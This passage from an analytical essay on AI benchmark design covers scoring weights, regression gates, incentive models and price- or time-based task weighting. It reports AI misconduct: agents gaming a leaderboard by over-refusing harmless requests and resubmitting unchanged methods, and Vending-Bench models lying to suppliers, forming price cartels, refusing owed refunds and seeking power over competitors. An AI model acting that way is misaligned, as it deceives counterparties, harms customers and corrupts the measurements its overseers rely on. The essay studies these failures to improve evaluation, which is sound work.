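score = (k/10) × geometric mean of the gaps closed on the k behaviors that improved

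Under this formula, a method that makes one behavior much worse can outscore a method that improves all ten. A method that closes 25% of the gap on all ten behaviors scores 25, while a method that closes 30% on nine and makes the tenth much worse scores 0.9 × 30 = 27. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added a no-regression rule, which rejects a method if any of the ten behaviors worsens by more than sampling noise can explain.

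The rule against trading one harm for another rejected only two of 340 submissions for the smaller model and none of 227 for the larger one. Refusing more was a much more attractive shortcut. Of the 73 submissions rejected for the smaller model, 69 had made it refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring of these reached 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted submission, and was safer on nine of the ten behaviors.

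That difference may not all have been an exploit. The rejected model averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusals) to 10 (refusing a plainly harmless request). The gate required a model to do no worse than the untrained model's average of 1.01. A designer willing to accept a few more refusals for a large reduction in harm might have preferred the rejected model.

The other gates dealt with less obvious shortcuts. One checked that the text was coherent, because a model that produces gibberish looks harmless. Another rejected models that had become more likely to mention that they were being tested, since good behavior during a test may not continue outside it.

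### When only money counts

In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI describes the score as the final account balance, averaged over five runs. Lying to a supplier or refusing a refund lowers the score only if it reduces profit.

Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, publishes reports on the models' conduct as well as their earnings. According to its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception and sought power over others to win. Opus 4.8 earned less but behaved much better. It still took part in price cartels, though less often.

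The behavior returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. In August, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

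The evidence is mixed on whether dishonesty produces the high scores. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both earned less than Opus 4.7, so Fable 5's dishonesty did not put it ahead. Petersson linked Opus 4.8's decline to Anthropic removing a part of its training meant to develop business skills. If that is right, Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was less skilled rather than because it was more honest.

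Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, according to Futurism. By Opus 4.6's own account, as retold by Claude World, refusing refunds had saved it hundreds of dollars over the year. As a rough estimate, deducting those refunds would leave most or all of its lead of roughly $2,500. Lying to suppliers may have been worth more, since one false claim about being a loyal customer led to a 40% price cut.

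A tester could penalize each model for the refunds it owed and the discounts it obtained by lying. A model that still led after these penalties would be better at running the business, even if it had behaved badly. The models were also following their instructions to maximize the balance. The score accurately measures profit in a simulation, but it leaves out conduct that would matter to a company's suppliers, customers and lawyers. This makes it an incomplete measure of whether a company can rely on an agent, which is closer to the purpose Epoch AI describes for the benchmark.

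### How a rule affects a model that never sees it

Developers use scores to make decisions, so a benchmark's scoring formula can affect a model's behavior even though the model usually has no access to it.

The simplest of these decisions is which version of a model to release. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions with the same ability, and chance moves each one's score by a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be, on average, about 1.9 points above that version's true level. If the versions also differ in how readily they guess, choosing the most accurate one favors versions that guess more, even if nobody intended to.

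Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by automated researchers. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Testing on fresh tasks removes gains from luck, because the same model is unlikely to be equally lucky again.

Selection can also continue after it stops producing useful gains. Chen and colleagues tested methods from different places on the leaderboard using Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behavior in simulated conversations. Lower Petri ratings are better.

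| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Scores above that brought little or no further improvement, although four methods per failure are too few to show that the gains had stopped. The lowest-ranked method for deception had a slightly positive leaderboard score but did worse than no training.

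Selecting among answers can also exploit the scoring rule, even if the model doesn't change. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a grader chooses the one with the highest score. If 1% of a model's answers contain something that fools the grader, a set of 100 answers will include at least one of them 63% of the time, so users will mostly receive answers that exploit the grader.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatically revised prompt for a system that looks for defects. After the revision, a language model judge accepted 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, because the new prompt made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

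Scores also influence models indirectly, by guiding the choice of training data. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the examples used to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of examples, and the Petri audit scored each resulting model. The best set, which had about 2,400 examples, produced a model with an alignment score of 65%. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

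Finally, a developer may train a model with a reward that scores answers the same way a benchmark does. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else encourages guessing on any set of questions, and the model can then guess on tests it has never seen. Keeping the test questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues described earlier, training for correctness alone made a model's stated confidence less accurate on unfamiliar datasets.

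### Where a developer's effort goes

The mathematical model by Haupt and colleagues also shows how a designer should choose the weights, given how a developer will respond. Here v is the stated weights and w is the value of the items to society.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | the scores on the items |
| v | the weight of each item in the benchmark |
| w | the value to society of a higher score on each item |
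| a | the effort put into each activity, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning |
| A | how much each activity raises each item |
| C | how expensive the activities are, alone and together |
| Σ | the random variation in the item scores, including how it is correlated |
| r | how strongly the developer dislikes risk |

The item scores are y = Aa plus random variation, and the benchmark score is vᵀy, the sum of each item's score multiplied by its weight. The effort costs ½aᵀCa, so each additional unit of an activity costs more than the last. The developer chooses a to maximize

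vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − ½r vᵀΣv

This is the expected score, minus the cost of the effort, minus an allowance for the risk that the effort does not pay off. The effort doesn't affect the last term. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca, so the best effort is

a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

An activity therefore gets more effort if it raises scores on heavily weighted items or if it is inexpensive. The expected item scores are Aa* = Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ describes how easily the scores improve. An off-diagonal entry of M is large when the same inexpensive activity raises the scores on both items. The cost of the effort is ½vᵀMv.

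The designer wants the value to society to be as large as possible after subtracting the cost and the risk:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, so the best weights are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With a single item, M and Σ become ordinary numbers, x for how easily the item improves and s for the variance of its score. The formula then simplifies to

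v* = xw / (x + rs)

If w = 1 and rs = 1, the best weight is 0.8 for an item with x = 4, 0.5 for one with x = 1, and 0.2 for one with x = 0.25. If the developer doesn't mind risk, or the score has no random variation, the best weight is 1 in all three cases.

In this model, an item shouldn't get less weight just because it is cheap to improve. The designer counts the developer's costs, so cheap improvements are good value. Noise lowers the best weights, but least for the cheapest items. Haupt and colleagues suggest that weights based on incentives would reduce the pull towards items that a laboratory can improve by training on example answers. But everything else being equal, their formula gives such items more weight, and it would reduce the pull only if those items were noisier or less valuable.

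#### What the benchmark leaves out

The model also does not account for scoring exploits, because it treats a higher item score as valuable however the developer achieved it, even if the answers were memorized rather than understood. With a small change, the model can represent this problem by including something that society values but the benchmark does not measure.

Haupt and colleagues adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of incentives for people with several tasks. A central idea in that analysis is that rewarding performance on one task can draw effort away from another that is harder to measure.

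Suppose a benchmark scores an agent's profit but not its honesty. Effort on either costs 1 on the diagonal of C, and an off-diagonal cost of 0.5 makes effort on one more expensive when there is more effort on the other. For simplicity, there is no noise. If profit has a weight of v and honesty has none, then a* = C⁻¹v gives

profit: 1.33v

honesty: −0.67v

Honesty thus falls below its starting level as the weight on profit rises. If society values both equally, with w = 1 for each, the benefit minus the cost is 0.67v − 0.67v², which is highest when the weight on profit, v, is 0.5. That is half of what the best weight would be if the benchmark could measure honesty too. If honesty is worth twice as much as profit, the best weight is zero, which means society would be better off if the benchmark did not score profit.

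Another response is to hide which tasks will count. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proves that no benchmark with a fixed, published set of tasks can always lead a developer to build the best model for society when other tasks matter too. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden pool, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks the pool might contain, including some the evaluator does not have.

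However, a score based on one task is very noisy. Averaging k tasks reduces the variance to about 1/k of the single-task variance but reveals k tasks in every round. In the model, the upper limit on the resulting harm grows in proportion to m/(m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of possible tasks. If F is 1,000 and each round reveals 50 tasks, this fraction reaches one half after 20 rounds. The evaluator therefore has to keep adding new kinds of tasks, not just new questions of the same kind. The argument also depends on developers' beliefs, since hidden tasks do little good if developers can guess what they are.

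### An audit of test items

Haupt and colleagues examined OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU and HellaSwag, to see what their formula might imply. They estimated how valuable, improvable and noisy the test items are.

The measure of value came from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model then chose the five work activities that each test item drew on most. Activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance received only 6% of the weight in these choices, while activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement received between 27% and 29%.

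Mathematics items scored lower than general-knowledge items across almost the whole range of values. For each of the 52 mathematics items in the sample, at least one general-knowledge item was also more valuable to workers on both measures. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true of about 97% of the general-knowledge items, and only 8 of the 317 items in the sample were exceptions. Both findings depend on whether a language model can correctly identify which work activities a mathematics problem represents.

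The median cost of a given improvement was 29 times as high for items cheapest to improve through pretraining as for those cheapest to improve with example answers. But estimates for single items were very uncertain. A HellaSwag question about dog tricks ranked 1,489th cheapest, with a plausible range from 194th to 13,373rd.

To measure noise, Haupt and colleagues compared eight training runs of the same small model that differed only in their random starting conditions. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag scores varied about three times as much as MMLU scores. HellaSwag's wrong answers were written to look plausible to weak models, so a small change in the model can change its answer.

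The audit ranks items on each of the three properties separately. It does not calculate a set of best weights, which would require the full matrices and a value for r. The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters, and the noise estimates come from models with 410 million. The survey covers workers but not customers, students or people affected by unsafe systems. The audit is more useful as a list of what a designer would need to know than as advice on which items to drop.

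### Do weights steer models?

The incentive model assumes that developers can improve some items without improving the rest. If one activity raised scores on every item, changing the weights would not change the kind of model a developer builds. For example, if more pretraining raised coding and science scores by the same amount, developers would put in the same effort whether coding counted for 70% of the total and science for 30%, or the reverse.

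Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on most others. To that extent, moving weight from one test of ability to another may change the ranking of close competitors without much effect on what developers do.

#### When more weight made things worse

Weights can also fail to work in training. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward combined whether the diagram followed the rules of the notation (syntax), how easy it was to read, and how well it matched a reference diagram. An invalid diagram received a reward of −1.

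They trained each model with equal weights, then with 3:1:1 weights favoring each quality in turn. The table shows each quality's score with equal weights and with triple weight on that quality.

| Favored quality | Llama 3.1 8B, equal → triple weight | Qwen 2.5 14B, equal → triple weight |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.888 → 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.923 → 0.946 |
| Match with the reference | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.548 |

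Llama got worse at whatever the reward favored. Qwen improved only in readability, and its change in syntax was not statistically significant. Rombach and colleagues point to the training method, in which the model produces four diagrams for each description and is reinforced for those that score above the group's average. If the four hardly differ in syntax, a reward based mostly on syntax gives the model little to learn from. Readability is easier to raise because a diagram can nearly always be made simpler.

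The result reflects the difficulty of training more than what the reward favored. The weights still gave the most credit for syntax, but training did not achieve the improvement they encouraged. Under the 3:1:1 score, which puts 60% of the weight on syntax, the Llama model trained on that reward scores 0.68, while the model trained with equal weights scores 0.86. A developer who used this score to choose between the two would pick the equally weighted one.

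Chance may also explain part of the difference. Rombach and colleagues tested two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward, written in separate code. When they trained Llama without first showing it example diagrams, its syntax score was 0.839 with one version and 0.664 with the other. This 0.175 gap is two thirds as large as the drop in the first row of the table. They trained each configuration only once, and the scores exclude invalid diagrams, which were more common in some runs than in others.

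Removing the penalty for invalid diagrams had no measurable effect on Llama but a large one on Qwen, which began to produce almost the same simple diagram for every description. Its readability score rose from 0.923 to 0.964, while its syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750. If invalid diagrams count as zero, as they did in that training run, the repetitive model averages 0.75 on the test set and the model trained with the penalty averages 0.76. So although the repetition looks like an exploit, and Rombach and colleagues compare it to one, it was not the best way to score under the rule used to train it.

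#### Behaviors that ability does not predict

Weights should matter more for behavior that does not improve automatically as models become more capable, and abstention is the clearest example. Jackson and colleagues found that models with high scores on the Intelligence Index did not reliably have low hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but guessed so often that they did poorly on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, did better on AA-Omniscience than several models that outranked it on the index.

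A developer can change how often a model abstains without waiting for a more capable model, and the scoring rule affects whether this is worthwhile. For example, additional training might lower a model's hallucination rate by 20 percentage points and its accuracy by 5.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on avoiding hallucination | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | −0.75 |
| 10% | 5% | +0.5 |
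| 5% | 10% | +1.75 |

The training raises the score under the Intelligence Index's current weights, shown in the middle row, but lowers it when all the weight is on accuracy. In that case, a developer who follows the score would leave the training out.

This shows that developers have an incentive, but not that they respond to it. Hallucination rates have fallen in some recent models, but customer complaints about invented facts already gave developers a reason to reduce hallucinations before any index counted them. A convincing test would change only the scoring weights.

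The work with automated researchers comes closest to such a test. They tried to raise whatever score they received, and the gate against unnecessary refusals changed which model won. Companies have to consider customers and regulators as well as leaderboards, so they probably respond less to a change in scoring than the automated researchers did. They are likely to respond most in behaviors such as refusing and abstaining, which a short period of training can change a great deal.

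## Weighting tasks by their value in the world

Developers focus on the tasks that earn the most points, so a benchmark designer may want to give the most points to the tasks that matter most outside the test. This requires a measure of how much each task matters, and the main measures rest on different assumptions.

| Source of the weights | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Market price | A task is worth what a buyer pays for it |
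| Time an expert needs | An hour of skilled work is worth the same whatever the task |
| Frequency of use | Every occurrence of a task matters equally |
| Preferences of users or workers | The people asked can judge what is valuable, and nobody else's interests count |

Price and frequency often have to be combined. Imagine that clients order 10,000 bug fixes a year at $50 each and ten new features at $32,000 each. They spend $500,000 on bug fixes and $320,000 on features. If a benchmark contains ten tasks of each kind and weights them by price, features get 99.8% of the score. To match the clients' spending, each task would need a weight of

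price × number of orders / number of benchmark tasks of that kind

Features then get 39%. Weighting by price alone is enough only if the benchmark is a random sample of all orders, because common tasks then appear more often.

### Money

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores models by the money they would have earned. It has more than 1,400 tasks from the freelance platform Upwork, with total payouts of over $1 million (*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). In some tasks the model writes code, which has to pass tests that experienced engineers checked three times. In others it acts as a manager and earns the payout if it chooses the same proposal as the original hiring manager. All the tasks concern the code of one company, Expensify (Inspect Evals, *SWE-Lancer*), so the prices reflect a single client's budget.

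Payouts range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. One $32,000 task counts as much as 640 tasks at $50, and it makes up about 3% of the total payout but less than 0.1% of the tasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch, passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks. The Decoder reported that it would have earned $208,050 of the $500,800 available in the public part of the benchmark, or 41.5%. An unweighted pass rate over both kinds of task must be between 26.2% and 44.9%, so the dollar score is near the top of that range. Management tasks are easier to pass by luck, because the model only has to choose among existing proposals. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer* lists a later score of 66.3% for GPT-5.1 Codex, but covers only four models, none recent.

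#### Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including product animations, floor plans and games. The model receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The paper uses this overall judgment because work could satisfy a detailed rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

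The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass, so every project counts equally. But project prices vary widely, with a median of $200, a mean of $633 and a maximum above $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also reported how much each model earned out of a possible $143,991. The number of projects in the table is calculated from the automation rate.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects | Dollars earned | Share of the money |
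|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, command line | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, computer use | 0.8% | 2 | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 0.1% |

Every model earned a smaller share of the money than its share of completed projects, because the projects it completed were priced below average. Weighting by price also changes the order. Grok 4 completed one more project than the command-line version of GPT-5 but earned $322 less, and the computer-use version of GPT-5 earned as much from two projects as Grok 4 did from five. Neither ranking is reliable, because the models completed so few projects.

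Price weighting also magnifies grading errors. If the evaluators had wrongly accepted one $10,000 project, worth almost six times what Manus earned in total, the model's score would have risen by 7 percentage points.

Models have since improved greatly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached an automation rate of 15.8% by mid-2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An automated judge would have scored Opus 4.8 at 18.8% and GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, so the benchmark still relies on human graders.

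Neither the automation rate nor the dollars earned accounts for the cost of running the model. Mazeika and colleagues' third measure, autoflation, does. It is the percentage by which the projects' total cost falls if the client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each. If a model completes a $100 project for $20 and fails a $900 project, the automation rate is 50%, the share of dollars earned is 10%, and autoflation is 8%. Including the model's cost can make a large difference for small jobs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, three quarters of the median project price.

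#### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used economic value to choose tasks but not to weight them. They selected 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, whatever its share of the economy. A sector just below the 5% cutoff has no tasks.

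Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons on the 220 public tasks. By February, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). It won 60% and tied 14%, while the standard GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead is three points when ties are included, but would be ten if only wins counted. More recently, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports an Elo rating of 1,861 for that model on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, but Elo ratings are not comparable with these percentages.

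Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated each task's dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The mean over the full set of 1,320 tasks is $391, the standard deviation is $1,297, and the most valuable task is worth $32,029. Weighting by these values would give that one task 6% of the total score.

A standard formula shows how much noise this would add. If N tasks have weights with mean m and standard deviation s, the score is about as precise as an unweighted score on

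N / (1 + (s/m)²)

tasks, provided success is unrelated to the weights. For GDPval this is 1,320 / (1 + (1,297/391)²), or about 110 tasks. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error from the choice of tasks would rise from 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points.

A task's price can also be much higher than the value of letting a model try it. Someone has to check the result and redo the task if it is not good enough. Let H be what the expert's work costs, R the cost of checking, M the cost of running the model and p the chance that the expert accepts the result. The average saving is

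pH − R − M

On the public tasks, H averaged $361 and R averaged $86, while M was less than a dollar. Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of outright wins as p. For GPT-5, with 39%, the saving is about $54 per task. For GPT-4o, with 12.5%, it is a loss of about $41, even though a score based on price would credit the model with $45. A model has to produce acceptable work about 24% of the time before trying it saves any money. (The calculation leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that the expert misses.)

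### Time

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses human time to put very different tasks on a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long skilled people take to complete it, or a researcher's estimate if nobody has completed it while being timed.

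Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. A task's length determines its position on the curve, not how many points it earns.

Each task's weight in the fit depends on how many similar tasks there are. If a family contains n tasks, each gets a weight of 1/√n, so the family has a total weight of √n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task. It would count 16 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same as the single task if all families had equal weight.

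This choice has little effect on the results. METR (2026) tested it along with other changes to the analysis, using a larger set of about 230 tasks in 80 families.

| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Weight all tasks equally | less than 10% |
| Count tasks longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
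| Leave out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | often a factor of two in either direction |

Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, gives them a weight of zero. Excluding them cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR considers the result an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

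*How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original test for having only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for comparing the leading models. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

The fitted curve can also penalize improvement. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon, the headline result, would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, its 80% horizon, the length of task the model completes four times out of five, would have almost doubled to more than two hours.

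Weighting tasks directly by time would have a much larger effect than METR's adjustment for families. For example, a model might pass 95% of 100 one-minute tasks, 60% of 20 one-hour tasks and 20% of five eight-hour tasks. It passes 86% of all the tasks but scores only 35% when they are weighted by length, because the five longest tasks have 65% of the weight.

These weights would also depend on whose time the designer measured. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. Timings vary even among people with similar backgrounds, and METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

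How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* points out that some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people but hard for AI, while others are the reverse. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Models still could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

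Weighting tasks by time can also rank them differently than weighting them by price. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's work can cost more than an average Remote Labor Index project, which takes 29 hours. Weighting by time would still make the freelance project count more than 14 times as much as the legal work.

### Preferences

If people can say which models they prefer, a designer can look for weights that reproduce their ranking. Gutierrez, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, do this with a method called BenchAlign. It gives each question its own weight and adjusts the weights so that the preferred model in each pair gets the higher score. Apart from a scaling factor, the loss for a pair in which model i is preferred to model j is

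ln(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' weighted scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred model leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

Gutierrez and colleagues used the Open LLM Leaderboard data described earlier, with results on 21,606 questions. They learned the weights from smaller models, then tested them on models with more than 30 billion parameters. When the target was one measure of helpfulness, BenchAlign ordered 76.5% of the pairs of models correctly, compared with 60.5% when they combined the existing scores. The rank correlation with the target rose from 0.33 to 0.71. The gains for honesty were similar.

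However, Gutierrez and colleagues simulated these preferences instead of collecting them from people who had used the models. They used reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers a judge would prefer. The training data for helpfulness came from human ratings, and the data for honesty came from GPT-4. The reward models then rated the language models' answers to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and BenchAlign learned its weights from the other five tests.

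BenchAlign's accuracy depended on the reward model. With a second reward model for helpfulness, it ordered only 63.7% of the pairs correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.39. If a reward model gives higher scores to long or confident answers, BenchAlign will give more weight to questions that models with that style tend to get right. The method also uses only the order of each pair, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, and one user's preference for a friendlier tone could cancel out another user's objection to dangerous advice.

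The learned weights are better suited to choosing a model than to setting development targets. A question can predict people's preferences without testing anything they value, just as shoe size predicts children's reading ability. If developers trained on heavily weighted questions, scores could rise without the models becoming more helpful. The method also allows negative weights, which would reward a developer for making a model answer some questions wrongly.

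### Should weights follow price?

Weighting tasks by price has some advantages over the alternatives. Price reflects what buyers were willing to pay for the work, and a benchmark designer can't easily adjust it to favor a particular model. Weighting by price also encourages developers to focus on work that people want done, whereas with equal weights the benchmark's emphasis depends on which tasks the designer happened to collect.

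A task's price need not reflect its value to anyone but the buyer. If a $50 security fix in free software saves 100,000 users one dollar each, it is worth $100,000 to them, but weighting by price counts it 1/640 as much as a $32,000 feature for one company. The price of a fake review campaign leaves out the harm to customers and honest competitors. Prices also depend on what buyers can afford, so a letter defending a tenant can count for less than an equally difficult letter for the landlord.

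Neither prices nor equal weights measure a task's benefit or harm to people other than the client, but a designer can correct prices where there is a good estimate of those effects. Price is therefore a reasonable starting point for work such as product design, where the client gets most of the benefit. For computer security, public health or basic research, the correction could be many times larger than the price, and the weights would mostly reflect the designer's estimates.

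The noise that expensive tasks add to a price-weighted score is easier to reduce. Benchmark designers can choose tasks with probability proportional to their price and then weight them equally. The expected score is the same as with price weights, but no single task dominates. This requires enough different expensive tasks, which take longer to collect and grade.

Designers could also weight tasks by the square root of the price, which would make a $32,000 task count 25 times as much as a $50 task instead of 640 times. Logarithms would compress the range further, but the ratio would then depend on the currency unit. It would be 2.7 with prices in dollars and 1.8 with prices in cents. With either method, the score would no longer be a share of the money. Publishing the plain pass rate next to the dollar score, as Mazeika and colleagues did, avoids choosing a compromise.

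Prices also change as models take over tasks. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Siddiq and Zhang's study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers between 2021 and 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the job categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% and shifted toward cheaper freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, based on research with Upwork published in November, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work.

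A benchmark that weights tasks by old prices can reward developers for work that has become cheap. Suppose it contains ten tasks that each cost $1,000, and a model completes eight of them, for a dollar-weighted score of 80%. If competition between models then lowers the price of those eight tasks to $20 each, the model scores only about 7% at the new prices, although it can still complete the same tasks.

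The lower score would misrepresent progress, because clients still get the work and now pay less for it. But it would help a developer decide what to improve next, since most of the remaining spending is on the two tasks the model cannot do. Economists measuring growth face a similar problem and often use fixed prices to compare output over time. A benchmark could use fixed prices to track progress and publish a second score at current prices as a target for developers.

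## Setting penalties by the harm of errors

A task's price shows what good work is worth to a buyer, but not how much damage bad work can do. To base a penalty on that damage, a designer can compare what happens after a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer:

L = (outcome with no answer − outcome with a wrong answer) / (outcome with a right answer − outcome with no answer)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, L is 9 and the confidence threshold is 90%.

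This ratio includes the harm of saying nothing. In the following hypothetical example, a patient's health ends up somewhere between 0 and 100.

| Question | Right advice | No advice | Wrong advice | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which drug to take for a mild rash | 100 | 90 | 0 | 9 | 90% |
| What to do about a severe allergic reaction | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 10% |

Wrong advice leaves the patient at 0 in both cases, but the penalty is 81 times as large for the rash, because a patient with a rash does well without any advice. If a model is 60% sure what to do about the allergic reaction, answering gives the patient an average of 60, compared with 10 for not answering. A benchmark with L = 9 for every question would give that answer an average score of −3, so the model would score higher by not answering. The right answer improves the patient's health by 10 points for the rash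 and 90 for the allergic reaction, so the question about the allergic reaction should have nine times the weight.

When an AI agent acts on its own, the harm of a mistake also depends on whether someone can undo it. Suppose a completed task saves a company $100, and a mistake deletes its customer database. If restoring a backup costs $500, L is 5 and the agent should act only when it is more than 83% sure. If there is no backup and the loss is $50,000, L is 500 and the threshold is 99.8%. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of these mistakes before they take effect would lower L to 50 and the threshold to 98%, ignoring the reviewer's pay. The gate in AutomationBench-AA does not distinguish between mistakes that can be undone and those that can't. BankerToolBench comes closer by giving more points to critical criteria.

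### Net benefit

Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whether a test result justifies treatment. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, measures how useful a test is for such decisions. Its central quantity is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number with the disease whom the test flags, and FP (false positives) is the number it flags wrongly. The threshold p is the lowest probability of disease at which the doctor would intervene. The formula gives the average score on a benchmark with a penalty of L = p/(1 − p) if right answers replace true positives, wrong answers replace false positives, and abstentions replace patients left alone.

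*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have a dangerous form of it. A second test detects 40% of the dangerous cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. For this doctor, missing a dangerous cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so L is 1/9.

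Among 1,000 men, the second test finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. The result is 40 − 90/9 = 30, equivalent to finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold | L | Biopsy men the test flags | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 35 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
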